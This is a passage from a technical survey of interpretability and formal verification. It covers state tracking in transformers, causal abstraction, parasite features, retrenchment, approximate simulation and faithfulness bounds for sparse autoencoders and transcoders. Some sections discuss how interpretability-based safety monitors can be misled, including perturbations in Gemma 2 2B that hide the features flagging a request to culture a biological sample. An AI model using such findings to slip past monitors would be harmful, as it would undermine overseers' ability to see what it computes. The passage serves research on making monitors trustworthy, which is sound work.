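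Low scores coincided with fragile behaviour. The model trained on shortest routes gave valid directions for 99% of trips, but only 69% when random legal turns replaced 1% of its choices. The model trained on random walks still gave valid directions for 74% of trips when random turns replaced 75% of its choices.

Othello models showed the same contrast between kinds of training data. The model trained on random games scored 0.98 for treating move sequences that lead to the same board alike. A model trained on championship games scored 0.00, although a nonlinear probe could decode about 90% of the board's squares from its activations. Vafa and colleagues also gave seating puzzles to eight language models of the time. GPT-4 solved every complete puzzle but scored only 0.21 for treating equivalent sets of clues alike. The highest score any model achieved on that measure was 0.53.

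Vafa et al. (2024) concluded that their models trained on taxi routes were very far from recovering the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the model trained on random walks and found a highly faithful map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could decode the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy. To test how the model updates that position, they inserted the vector for one intersection, fed the model a legal move, and checked which intersection's signal grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of streets, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3%.

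Of the tests in these studies, this one comes closest to testing the result rule directly, and the rule fails for almost a quarter of the streets. But the test is harder than an ordinary ride, because the model normally also gets its position from several earlier steps, and Beckmann and colleagues had averaged out the rest of the route. On ordinary rides, separate linear probes for each move found the correct next intersection in 89.2% of cases.

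Beckmann and colleagues trace the model's errors to overlap among the directions that represent intersections. The model stores 4,516 of these directions in a space of 1,600 dimensions. When the signal for the true position is weak, noise can make the wrong intersection look active. This is often harmless, because intersections with similar directions tend to allow the same moves. In about a quarter of the illegal moves, the strongest signal was for the correct intersection, but weaker signals for others still influenced the output. A probe that reports only the strongest signal would miss the problem in those cases.

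The signal weakened most when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. These situations made up 0.1% of the training distribution but 5.4% of a stress test with more distant destinations. In that test, probes still decoded the position with 99% accuracy, but 8.5% of rides included an illegal move. As with the room that never held more than 20 people, the training data rarely included the conditions in which the fault appears.

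The low score for treating the same state alike also has a different explanation from the one Vafa and colleagues gave. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection, and 94 pairs failed the test. In every pair, both routes decoded to the correct intersection, and the errors arose later, during the difficult continuations. The model can therefore contain a good map and still break the result rule, which a guarantee about its directions would depend on.

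### Building the rule into the network

One response is to train the model to update its state consistently. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) train a transformer and a small second network that predicts the transformer's next hidden state from the current one and the next symbol. They prove that if both networks reach their objectives exactly, the hidden state contains everything from the past that helps to predict the future. Ordinary next-symbol training doesn't guarantee this, because a transformer can always look up earlier symbols. The second network supplies the missing function step(h, x), at least approximately, but someone must still find the retrieve function.

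Other researchers change the architecture. A state-space model is a recurrent network that updates its hidden state by matrix multiplication, which allows fast parallel training. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) shows that a simple linear version can track rearrangements of objects once its matrix is allowed to depend on the input. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) trains models on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tests them on up to 500. The widely used model Mamba does poorly on some of the harder machines, such as one that tracks the even rearrangements of five objects, while the paper's new design does well.

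Exact tracking is possible in principle. *Semidirect Fourier Delta Attention* (2026) gives a construction that represents each state by a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and each event by a matrix that moves the 1 to the position for the next state. For a room that holds at most two people, the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) represent zero, one and two people, and a person entering shifts the 1 right by one place. The calculation uses only zeros and ones, so errors don't accumulate, and a short induction proves it correct for event sequences of every length. But it needs one dimension for each state, which is impractical for board game positions. Training may also again produce 0.98 where the construction has 1.

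The recurrent model in *A Held-Out Transition-Pair Falsifier for Long-Horizon Non-Abelian State Tracking* (2026) has a built-in projection that maps its continuous hidden state to one of finitely many symbolic states, which it outputs. The projection is both the retrieve function, which translates hidden states into machine states, and the output function, so the output is correct whenever the translated state is. It remains to prove that the learned updates agree with the machine's.

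## Testing a translation by intervening on hidden states

In the Othello studies, researchers edited the network's activations as well as decoding the board position from its hidden state, because decoding alone doesn't show that the network uses the position. Causal abstraction generalizes such experiments into a definition. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the two respond in the same way to matching interventions.

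### Swapping one variable

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, study a small task in which a network receives four vectors. It must answer "true" if the statements x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄ are both true or both false. One algorithm for this task is:

```
v₁ = (x₁ equals x₂)
v₂ = (x₃ equals x₄)
output = (v₁ equals v₂)
```

An interchange intervention tests whether the network uses v₁. It needs two inputs, a base and a source. Suppose v₁ is true and v₂ is false for the base, so the correct output is "false", and v₁ is false for the source. If we run the algorithm on the base but insert the source's v₁, both variables are false and the output becomes "true". If part of the network's hidden state holds v₁, replacing that part with the source's version should change the network's answer in the same way.

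Networks often spread a variable over many units, so copying a few units may not copy the whole variable. An alignment map φ is an invertible function that rewrites the hidden state as another list of numbers of the same length, in which certain positions are supposed to hold v₁. Because φ is invertible, we can change those positions and convert the result back into an ordinary hidden state. The simplest φ leaves the hidden state unchanged. A rotation can pick out directions that combine many units, and a nonlinear φ can also isolate variables encoded along curves.

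Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search, which finds φ by training:

1. Choose a layer, and decide how many positions each variable gets.
2. Pick a base and a source. Run the algorithm on the base with the source's value of the variable, and record the output.
3. Run the network on both inputs up to the chosen layer and apply φ to both hidden states. Copy the variable's positions from source to base, apply the inverse of φ, and run the remaining layers.
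4. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's, and adjust φ to reduce the difference. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. Repeat this for many pairs, then test φ on new ones.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the outputs match. If φ makes the outputs match, researchers take that as evidence that the network implements the algorithm, although the method never checks a value of v₁ directly.

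### Agreement on states that never occur

Causal abstraction uses the same two-route picture as data refinement. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call a translation consistent if the two routes agree. Causal abstraction adds the interventions. With τ for the translation from hidden states to the algorithm's variables, the two conditions are:

```
result rule:         retr(step(h, x)) = δ(retr(h), x)
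causal abstraction:  τ(network after a swap) = algorithm after the matching swap
```

The result rule must hold only for states that satisfy the invariant. Causal abstraction also requires agreement on artificial states created by a swap. In the version researchers use in practice, each swapped value must come from a run on some input, but the combination may be one that no input produces.

A correct program can fail this stricter test. Suppose the machine-room program stores the list of people together with its length, and START checks only the length. If we copy the list, but not the length, from an empty room into a room with two people, the retrieve function elems(l) gives the empty set, so the specification's result is "started". But the stored length is still 2, so the program returns "refused". The refinement proof is unaffected, because the invariant excludes this state and no sequence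 of operations leads to it, but the interchange intervention still counts as a failure.

The failed swap shows that START depends on the length and not on the list. A refinement proof doesn't need to establish this, but interpretability researchers want to know it. Copying the list and the length together would have worked, so a failed swap can also mean that the experimenter copied too little of the state.

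Causal abstraction covers more states in principle, but experiments test only a sample of them, so even a score of 100% is not a proof.

### A map that can match anything

The definition sets no limit on how complicated φ may be. Sutter and colleagues prove that the test is then empty, because every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
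- In every layer, different inputs produce different hidden states.
- In every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that leads to it.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order of layers, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit and leave at least one spare unit per layer.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights satisfy the second assumption with probability 1, if we ignore rounding.

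The proof turns φ into a lookup table for the algorithm's answers. A countable set of inputs can produce only countably many hidden states in a layer, so we can choose a φ whose output differs at every position between any two of these states. Each position then identifies the whole state, and with it the input. After a swap, one position identifies the source and the others identify the base, which is enough to determine what the algorithm would answer. The layer also has uncountably many unused vectors that lead to that answer, and the inverse of φ can send each swapped combination to one of them.

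This can work even if the network does not contain v₁. Causal abstraction was meant to be stricter because it also covers artificial states, but an unrestricted φ determines where those states end up.

The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists. To see whether training can find one, Sutter and colleagues used a reversible neural network as φ. On the task with four vectors, rotations matched the algorithm much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network stores the two comparisons. With the nonlinear φ, the score was nearly perfect in every layer, so this pattern disappeared. Even when the network under test had only random weights, the most complex φ scored over 80%.

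Sutter and colleagues then tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. Each test sentence introduces two people, has one give something to the other, and stops just before the recipient's name, which the model should predict. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second.

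Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learn this task, but the nonlinear φ reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. The randomly initialised models don't solve the task, so they violate the theorem's last assumption, and the experiment therefore includes cases the theorem doesn't cover.

A network that cannot do the task can still match an algorithm that can. When the base and the source are different sentences, φ can use the information in the two hidden states to compute the answer and then select a hidden state that produces it. When they are the same sentence, the swap changes nothing, φ and its inverse cancel out, and the network gives its usual wrong answer, but such pairs are presumably rare in the test data.

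### Joining two unrelated directions

Allowing only simple maps may reduce this problem without eliminating it. For the largest Pythia model, the score of a linear φ rose during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while an eight-layer φ scored nearly 100% throughout. But Sutter and colleagues also found linear maps that scored higher than the model itself, so even a linear φ may perform part of the computation attributed to the model.

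A later paper by an overlapping team, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), describes a specific way linear maps go wrong. It considers a hidden state with two unrelated directions, a detecting direction that separates inputs into two groups and a steering direction that changes the output. A parasite feature is a variable that φ creates by joining the two directions, although the network doesn't use one to control the other.

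Suppose the hidden state contains one value for the gender of a sentence's subject and another for grammatical number. A number value above 0.5 makes the network write "are", and a value below −0.5 makes it write "is". Both subjects below are singular, so the network correctly writes "is" for both:

| Subject | Gender | Number | Number − gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| The woman | 1 | −1 | −2 |

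Let φ output the gender and the difference in the last column. This map is linear, and it is invertible because adding the two outputs gives back the number. Copying the gender from the woman's sentence into the man's changes the outputs of φ to 1 and 0, so the number becomes 0 + 1 = 1 and the network writes "are". The swap makes it look as if a feminine subject requires a plural verb, though the network never uses gender to choose the verb.

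For this to work on every pair of inputs, φ must turn a difference along the detecting direction into a suitable shift along the steering direction. Let k be the size of the shift per unit of difference. Two conditions on k have to hold:

```
k · D > m + t      a swap between groups changes the output
k · s < g          a swap within a group does not
```

D is the separation between the groups along the detecting direction, and s is the largest spread within a group. On the steering direction, t is the threshold for changing the output, m is the largest absolute value that ordinary inputs produce, and g is the smallest distance between an ordinary value and a threshold. A suitable k exists if g/s > (m + t)/D. In the example, D = 2, m = 1, t = 0.5 and g = 0.5. If s were 0.2, any k between 0.75 and 2.5 would work, and the map above uses k = 1.

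Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that an invertible linear φ can pass the test under these conditions, provided the two directions are not parallel. We cannot choose k freely when φ is a rotation, so the theorem for rotations requires a wider separation between the groups.

Their proof also relies on a condition that the theorem doesn't state. The proof shows that a swap within a group leaves the network's output unchanged, which matches the algorithm only if the network already follows the algorithm on ordinary inputs. The network in the gender example doesn't, since copying the gender from one woman's sentence into another's leaves the verb as "is". So in the experiment, they trained φ to leave the verb unchanged for such pairs.

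The experiment used a Pythia model with a billion parameters and sentences such as "The woman next to the counter". The map was a rotation followed by a linear transformation of only two coordinates. On sentences not used in training, swapping the supposed variable strongly shifted the model towards the verb form that the invented rule requires. A rotation alone had a weaker effect. The same was true in Qwen2-1.5B, where the map with the added transformation had a best score of 2.83 on a logarithmic scale, against 2.03 for a rotation alone. In GPT-2 Medium, however, rotations did just as well, scoring 2.53 against 2.46 for the richer map, so allowing only rotations may not prevent the problem.

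### The carried digit

That parasite feature is unlikely to mislead anyone, because nobody would seriously propose that gender determines verb number. Addition is more worrying because the false explanation is plausible. To add 27 and 64, people carry a 1 from the units to the tens and get 91. Adding 18 and 11 needs no carry. If a language model stores the carry as a variable, copying "no carry" from the second sum into the first should change its answer from 91 to 81.

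Llama 3.1 8B answers over 99% of such additions correctly, but earlier researchers could not locate a carry variable using rotations. Sutter, Yao and colleagues located one with their slightly richer map, a result that could easily have been mistaken for a discovery about how the model adds. They then looked for signs that the variable was parasitic.

Removing the two-dimensional subspace that φ had found lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces left an average accuracy of 99.12%, with a variation of 0.13 points. The subspace may therefore contribute slightly, but the model can add without it. This evidence isn't conclusive, because other parts of a language model can sometimes compensate for a removed part.

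A more persuasive check kept the same detecting direction but changed the carry's supposed effect. A carry should change the sum by 10, but the same kind of map could also make it change the sum by any whole number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% success for each. No sensible method of addition works like this, so success with 10 is weak evidence that the model uses the carry to change the sum by 10.

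The hidden states support the same conclusion. When Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved a state around in the two-dimensional subspace, the presence of a carry varied along one diagonal and the effect on the sum varied along the other. In contrast, for a genuine variable, whether a verb's subject is singular or plural, the hidden states of ordinary singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. The experiment casts doubt only on this particular carry variable, and the model may still represent the carry in some nonlinear way.

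### Several algorithms in one network

Even a perfect score may not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to check almost every possible explanation. One network computes exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute this from simpler operations:

```
(A or B) and not (A and B)
(A and not B) or (B and not A)
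```

The two formulas have different intermediate values, so they are different algorithms with the same output. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on a network with two hidden layers of three units each and found perfect alignments for both. There were 159 perfect alignments, counting each placement of the variables separately.

They also started from the network instead of the algorithm and found 85 sub-networks that could each compute exclusive or alone, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per sub-network. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of such explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect alignment.

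Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations but did not make the explanation unique. The same problem appeared in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid sub-networks.

These totals include cases where the same algorithm fits in more than one place. Those fits can be consistent with each other, since a network can store a variable twice, just as the machine-room program stored both a list and its length. Alignments with different algorithms are harder to accept if we want to know which one the network runs.

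Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. Several explanations may serve equally well for predicting or controlling the output, but the usual tests need further conditions if the purpose is to reveal how the network works. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, because having one extra unit is a poor reason to reject an explanation that uses a completely different algorithm.

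### What stricter tests can catch

The answer-table problem is a reason to test φ on inputs of a new kind. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used one set of names for training and another for testing, φ no longer matched the algorithm well. This mismatch had not appeared with an ordinary split, where the test sentences were new but used names from training.

A parasite feature can pass even that test. Sutter, Yao and colleagues invented a rule in which reviews of entertainment are positive and reviews of food are negative, regardless of the adjectives. They trained φ on words such as "movie" and "dinner", then tested it on "concert" and "breakfast" with new adjectives. Swapping the topic still made the intended answer about 37 times more likely relative to the other answer. φ had identified two directions that exist in the model and also work for new words.

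Removing the supposed variable can detect parasites that held-out tests miss, but only if the network performs the task. A more widely applicable test is to try the same kind of map on an absurd algorithm. If that algorithm also scores highly, a high score for the sensible one is weak evidence that the network implements it.

Many alignments score well above chance but far below 100%. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, sort the inputs to find where such an alignment works. They keep only inputs that the network handles correctly and test the swap in both directions for many pairs. They draw a graph with inputs as points and successful pairs as lines. If every pair in a group is connected, the abstraction held in every test on those inputs. In practice, they look for groups in which at least 98% of pairs are connected, and train a classifier to predict which group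 a new input belongs to.

Their first example is a GPT-2 model trained to compute a logical formula:

```
output = (o₁ and o₂) or o₃
```

The model gets 99.7% of test cases right. At one early position, an alignment for the output variable scored about 78%. Sorting the inputs gave two groups, and swaps usually worked within each group and failed between them. The expression "o₁ and o₂" was false for nearly all inputs in one group and true for nearly all in the other.

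A feature that carries only o₃ would explain this. When "o₁ and o₂" is false for both inputs, the output equals o₃, so swapping o₃ has the same effect as swapping the output. When it is true for both, the output is true whatever o₃ is. The swap fails only when "o₁ and o₂" is true for one input and false for the other, and the source's o₃ is false. Since each of the three variables is true half the time, such a feature should pass about 81% of random swaps, close to the observed 78%.

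Li and colleagues then added "o₁ and o₂" as a separate variable, and the search found a nearly perfect alignment for it elsewhere in the network. They repeated the procedure and also found o₁.

The groups resemble the invariants of data refinement, since both restrict the states on which a translation has to work. But an invariant comes with a proof that no operation leads outside it, whereas Li and colleagues choose their groups by looking at which swaps succeed, so a good score within a group partly reflects the selection. The classifier is a useful check on this because it has to predict which group an input belongs to, for inputs that the sorting did not use. But sorting alone cannot rule out a parasite feature, because under the right conditions its swaps succeed for every pair.

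### When a contrived translation does harm

As Gannon and colleagues observed, the retrieve function doesn't appear in a refinement proof's conclusion about a program's behaviour, so it can be as contrived as we like. With a prophecy variable, the Phoenix cinema's "booked" can translate to "ticket 2 has been set aside" when no ticket has been, yet the proof still correctly shows that customers cannot tell the Phoenix from the Apollo.

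This reasoning also applies to networks. Suppose someone used an enormous table as the retrieve function and proved the initial-state rule, the result rule and the correctness of the outputs for every reachable hidden state. The network would then be correct, however strange the table. The random language models don't contradict this, because their ordinary outputs are wrong and the proof would fail on those outputs whatever the translation.

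When people read the translation itself, it has to be right, and correct outputs don't guarantee that. A manager at the Phoenix who wrongly believes that ticket 2 is aside will look for it and find nothing. Someone who watches a network through a monitor depends on the translation in the same way, for example when they act because the monitor translates a hidden state as "pedestrian detected".

A full proof limits how wrong the label can be. If the specification is deterministic and has one initial state, it can be in only one state after any series of inputs. The initial-state rule and the result rule then require the retrieve function to return that state for every hidden state the network reaches. A proved translation of a board position therefore gives the right position, even if its formula is bizarre. A translation can go wrong when the specification leaves a choice open, as the Apollo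 does with its tickets, or when the only evidence is a sample of successful swaps.

Even a correct label can mislead people about what the network will do. Suppose a driving network brakes at painted crossings. One direction in its hidden state separates scenes with pedestrians from scenes without them, but the network doesn't use that direction for braking. An alignment map could combine it with the direction that triggers braking, and swaps would then make it seem that the car brakes because it detects pedestrians. On a road without a painted crossing, the monitor would correctly report a pedestrian, but the car would not brake.

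The sources support parts of this argument, but the comparison between program proofs and monitors is an inference. Gannon and colleagues support the claim that a contrived translation is harmless in a proof about behaviour, and Abadi and Lamport's prophecy variables show how contrived such a translation can be. Sutter, Yao and colleagues support the warning about interpreting a contrived translation. They argue that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful interpretation.

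Méloux and colleagues describe an earlier dispute that depended on the same distinction. Makelov and colleagues had warned that interventions can activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent how a network works. Wu and colleagues replied that explanations from distributed alignment search are still useful for predicting and manipulating the network. This is a good defence if the aim is to control the output, because swapping a parasite feature does change the verb, but it is a poor defence of using the explanations in a monitor, where they have to describe what the network does when nobody intervenes.

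## Proving how far a translation can be wrong

The result rule requires exact agreement, which learned translations seldom provide. In the taxi model that Beckmann and colleagues examined, the rule failed for almost a quarter of the streets. An engineer can still try to prove a limit on how wrong such a translation gets, using one of two theories of inexact refinement that predate modern language models. Retrenchment lists the situations in which the match may fail, while approximate simulation allows a small mismatch everywhere and limits its size.

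### Writing the exceptions into the rule

Retrenchment grew out of a practical problem with refinement, which Banach and Poppleton illustrate in *Retrenchment* with a specification that uses ordinary whole numbers and a program that stores numbers of limited size. At the limit, the specification can still add 1 but the program cannot, so refinement fails even if the program works everywhere else. Adding the limits to the specification makes it harder to read, because just two limited quantities split an operation into four cases.

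Retrenchment leaves the specification alone and loosens the rule instead:

```
result rule:   rel(a, c) ∧ preA(a) ∧ postC(c, c′)
                 ⇒ ∃a′ · postA(a, a′) ∧ rel(a′, c′)

retrenchment:  rel(a, c) ∧ within(a, c) ∧ postC(c, c′)
                 ⇒ ∃a′ · postA(a, a′) ∧ (rel(a′, c′) ∨ concedes(a′, c′))
```

The within relation limits which states the rule covers. The concedes relation describes what may be true after a step that breaks the retrieve relation. Both can also depend on inputs, and the concedes relation can depend on outputs and earlier values.

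*Engineering and theoretical underpinnings of retrenchment* (Banach, Poppleton and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a specification that stores any quantity of numbers and a program whose list has room for ten. When a user adds an eleventh number, the specification stores it, but the program reports "full" and enters an error state. The concedes relation describes this outcome. Alternatively, the within relation could exclude full lists. No concession would then be needed, but the proof would no longer cover what happens when the list is full.

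Conceding a step gives up the induction that made refinement useful. The refinement rule ensures that the retrieve relation is true again after each step, so the rule applies to the next one. After a conceded step, the relation may be false, and the rule then guarantees nothing about later steps. In the example, the user can only reset the program, which empties its list. The specification has no reset operation and still holds eleven numbers, so no run of the specification matches the whole run of the program.

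The drifting counter, which adds 0.98 for each person instead of 1, has the same problem. A concedes relation could allow the translated count to be one too low when more than 25 people are in the room. The step from 25 people to 26 then satisfies the rule, but the rule does not cover the step from 26 to 27, because the translated count is already wrong at 26.

The rule can also become trivial, because any program is a retrenchment of any specification with matching operations if the within relation is always false or the concedes relation is always true. Banach and colleagues acknowledge this and compare retrenchment to natural language, which is useful even though people can talk nonsense in it. Somebody therefore has to read the two relations and judge whether the exceptions they allow are acceptable.

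The Mondex electronic purse, a smartcard for holding money, shows what that judgement involves. Its developers produced a refinement proof in the 1990s and achieved the highest security rating then available, but their models left out some features of the real card. In *Retrenchment and the Mondex Electronic Purse*, Banach, Poppleton and colleagues discuss several of these gaps, and each needs a different kind of argument:

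- The models number transactions without limit, while the card has a largest number. The engineers have to choose a limit that no card will reach in its lifetime.
- The models keep an unlimited log of failed transfers, while the card has room for about five. Users will fill the log, so the card has to tell them to visit a bank and have its contents archived.
- The models give every possible log its own code, which tells the card that it may delete that log. The card uses a hash function, which can give two logs the same code, so a card could delete records that nobody has archived. The argument that this is acceptable rests on how unlikely it is.

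A learned translation is most like the hash function, because engineers usually know how often it fails but not when. Writing a concedes relation requires a description of the states in which the translation fails, and a test accuracy of 99% does not provide one.

### Staying close

Approximate simulation keeps the induction. Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, start from the observation that exact agreement is too strict for systems that interact with the physical world. They require the outputs of two systems to start close and remain close. With q₁ for a state of the implementation and q₂ for a state of the simpler model, a relation R is an approximate simulation with precision ε if every related pair meets two conditions:

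```
distance(output(q₁), output(q₂)) ≤ ε

for every step q₁ → q₁′ there is a step q₂ → q₂′
    with the same label, such that R(q₁′, q₂′)
```

Every initial state of the implementation must also have a related initial state in the model. If ε is 0, this is ordinary forward simulation.

The second condition keeps R true after every step, so the outputs stay within ε of each other for as long as the systems run. A safety property of the model therefore carries over to the real system if the model satisfies it with enough margin. Suppose a simplified model of a car always keeps a gap of more than 2 m, and the real car's gap differs from the model's by at most 0.5 m. The real gap is then always more than 1.5 m.

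Precisions add up when engineers chain several models. If one system approximates a second to within 0.3 and the second approximates a third to within 0.2, the first approximates the third to within 0.5. An exact development like seL4's can have any number of layers without weakening the result, but every inexact layer reduces the remaining margin.

### When errors grow

The difficult part is finding an R that every step preserves. "The translation is off by at most ε" may be true now and false after the next step, because a step can enlarge an existing error as well as add a new one. Let e be the error before a step and e′ the error after it. Suppose each step multiplies the old error by at most L and adds at most 0.01:

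```
e′ ≤ L·e + 0.01
```

If the error starts at zero, its bound after n steps is 0.01 × (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹). Small changes in L make an enormous difference:

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.099 | 0.50 | 11.6 |
| 100 | just under 0.100 | 1.00 | 1,378 |

With L = 0.9, the bound never exceeds 0.1, because an error of 0.1 shrinks to 0.09 before the step adds 0.01. "The error is at most 0.1" is therefore an invariant, so the proof covers runs of any length. With L = 1.1, the bound becomes useless within 50 steps, even if each step is almost perfect. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound, but this argument cannot prove it.

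In *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for incrementally stable switched systems*, Girard, Pola and Tabuada (2008) use an inequality of this form to replace a physical system with a finite model. They place a grid over the possible states, and the model moves to a nearby grid point after each step. The method works for systems in which any two runs with the same inputs converge, which makes L less than 1.

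It can still require a very fine grid. In one of their examples, a power converter, L is about 0.993, so errors shrink by only about 0.7% per step. Guaranteeing a precision of ε then requires a grid whose rounding error is at most ε/145. They first built a model with a precision of 2.6, which they describe as too poor for practical use. The region where the controller had to keep the converter was only 0.4 wide in one direction and 0.1 in the other.

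A network that has to store information cannot shrink every difference between its hidden states, because that would erase the information along with the errors. If every step reduced the difference between two hidden states by 10%, then after 50 identical events the states for three people and four people in the machine room would be only 0.5% as far apart as they were at first.

Separate clusters avoid this conflict. Suppose each step halves the distance between the stored count and the correct whole number, then adds an error of at most 0.01. The stored count stays within 0.02 of the correct number, which is much less than the distance of 1 between 3 and 4. The drifting counter has no such correction, so its error grows with the number of people in the room. Networks whose hidden vectors form tight clusters, like some that Michaud and colleagues studied, are therefore better candidates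 for a proof than networks that store continuous quantities.

### Stand-ins for the layers of a language model

Large language models store far more than a count, and nobody has a complete specification of what their hidden states should represent. Researchers often train a second, more readable network to stand in for part of the model, then interpret the stand-in. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) measures and bounds the difference between such stand-ins and the model.

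They study two kinds. A sparse autoencoder takes the hidden vector h at some layer, converts it into a much longer list of numbers called features, and tries to reconstruct h from that list. Training keeps nearly all the features at zero for any given input. A transcoder has the same structure, but tries to reproduce what the layer's feed-forward network (its MLP) computes from h:

```
features      =  φ(W₁·h + b₁)
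stand-in(h)   =  W₂·features + b₂

sparse autoencoder:   stand-in(h) ≈ h
transcoder:           stand-in(h) ≈ MLP(h)
```

W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are learned, and φ is a simple function such as ReLU. For GPT-2, h has 768 coordinates and the list has 24,576 features. Another language model usually labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it, giving labels such as "mold growth and health implications". The labelled features are then a candidate translation of the hidden state.

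Ladner and Althoff first tested whether the strongest features survive a paraphrase. For each sentence, they recorded the hidden vectors that several paraphrases produced at one chosen word, and drew the smallest box containing them. They then searched the box for the point at which the 20 strongest features differed most from those of the original sentence. The overlap is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either, so 14 shared features give 14/26, or 0.54. These are the averages over all layers:

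| Model | Stand-in | One word replaced by a synonym | Whole sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | transcoder | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | transcoder | 0.64 | 0.35 |
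| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.20 |

One example sentence asks how someone could "culture" a sample with laboratory equipment bought online. In Gemma 2 2B, four of the eight strongest features at the word "culture" concerned biology. Ladner and Althoff built a box from synonym replacements, such as "somebody" for "someone", and found a point in it where none of those four features was in the top eight. A safety monitor that relied on those features would miss the request.

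The search looks for the worst point in the box, though, and perhaps no real sentence produces it. The results show how fragile the features are near real sentences, but not how often an ordinary paraphrase would mislead a monitor.

A change of features also does not prove that the stand-in is wrong. If the model treats two paraphrases differently, a correct stand-in has to change too. GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction in 21% of cases where a synonym replaced a single word. But a useless stand-in that always showed the same harmless features would have a perfect overlap. Ladner and Althoff therefore also compare the stand-in with the model directly.

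### Bounding the difference

They call a stand-in δ-equivalent to the model over a set of hidden vectors H if no coordinate ever differs by more than δ:

```
autoencoder:  |h − stand-in(h)|       ≤ δ   in every coordinate, for every h in H
transcoder:   |MLP(h) − stand-in(h)|  ≤ δ   in every coordinate, for every h in H
```

A proved value of δ is a faithfulness bound. To find one, Ladner and Althoff combine the two computations into a single network that outputs their difference, and apply the verification toolbox CORA. They try a smaller δ if CORA proves the current one, and a larger δ if it doesn't. They also search for the largest difference that occurs in H, so the best possible δ lies between the largest difference found and the smallest δ proved.

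The verifier gets a tighter limit on the difference between the layer and the stand-in by subtracting their formulas before it calculates limits. Suppose h is a single number between 0 and 10, the layer computes 3h, and the stand-in computes 2.9h plus an error between −0.05 and 0.05. Separate limits for the two outputs are 0 to 30 and −0.05 to 29.05, which would allow a difference of up to 30.05. Subtracting the formulas first leaves 0.1h and the small error, so the difference is at most 1.05. Once the verifier replaces φ with a linear approximation and an error range, it can also merge W₁ and W₂ into a single matrix, so it never has to store a region with one dimension for each of the stand-in's thousands of features. A typical check of one sentence at one layer took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

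For GPT-2, the autoencoder at layer 1 had a typical bound below 1, and paraphrasing moved the model's own hidden vectors by similar amounts. The bounds rose in later layers, and Ladner and Althoff argue that some of those stand-ins are too inaccurate for meaningful interpretation. The differences found by the search also rose, so the increase is not due only to an imprecise verifier. Transcoders generally had larger gaps than autoencoders, as expected, since they have to imitate a computation instead of copying their input.

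The other model families showed the same pattern, but the verifier was less precise for stand-ins that switch features on abruptly. One such stand-in, an autoencoder at layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, keeps only the 32 strongest of its 131,072 features. The typical difference lay between 0.055 and 0.225 when one word changed, and between 0.187 and 1.935 when the whole sentence changed. In the second case, the verifier could not determine for nearly all features whether they would be among the 32.

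### Training the stand-in for the proof

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the autoencoder at layer 6 of GPT-2 with an added penalty on the size of the difference region that the verifier computes. Retraining reduced the proved bound by about 90%. The average number of active features on the original sentences fell from 74.4 to 13.9, but reconstruction of those sentences became slightly less accurate.

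A 90% reduction still left a large gap. With the standard settings, the median bound after retraining was 50.5, and a quarter of the sentences had bounds above 872. The median box extended only 0.69 from its centre in any coordinate. A stand-in that always returned the centre of one such box would have a bound of 0.69 for that box, though it would be useless for other sentences. The retrained autoencoder has the much harder task of handling every sentence, but its guarantee is weak compared with the size of the region it covers.

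The benefit of retraining also depends on the size of the region it is meant to cover. Retraining lowered the median bound from 320 to 95 when every coordinate could change by 0.1, but raised it from 11 to 30 when they could change by only 0.01.

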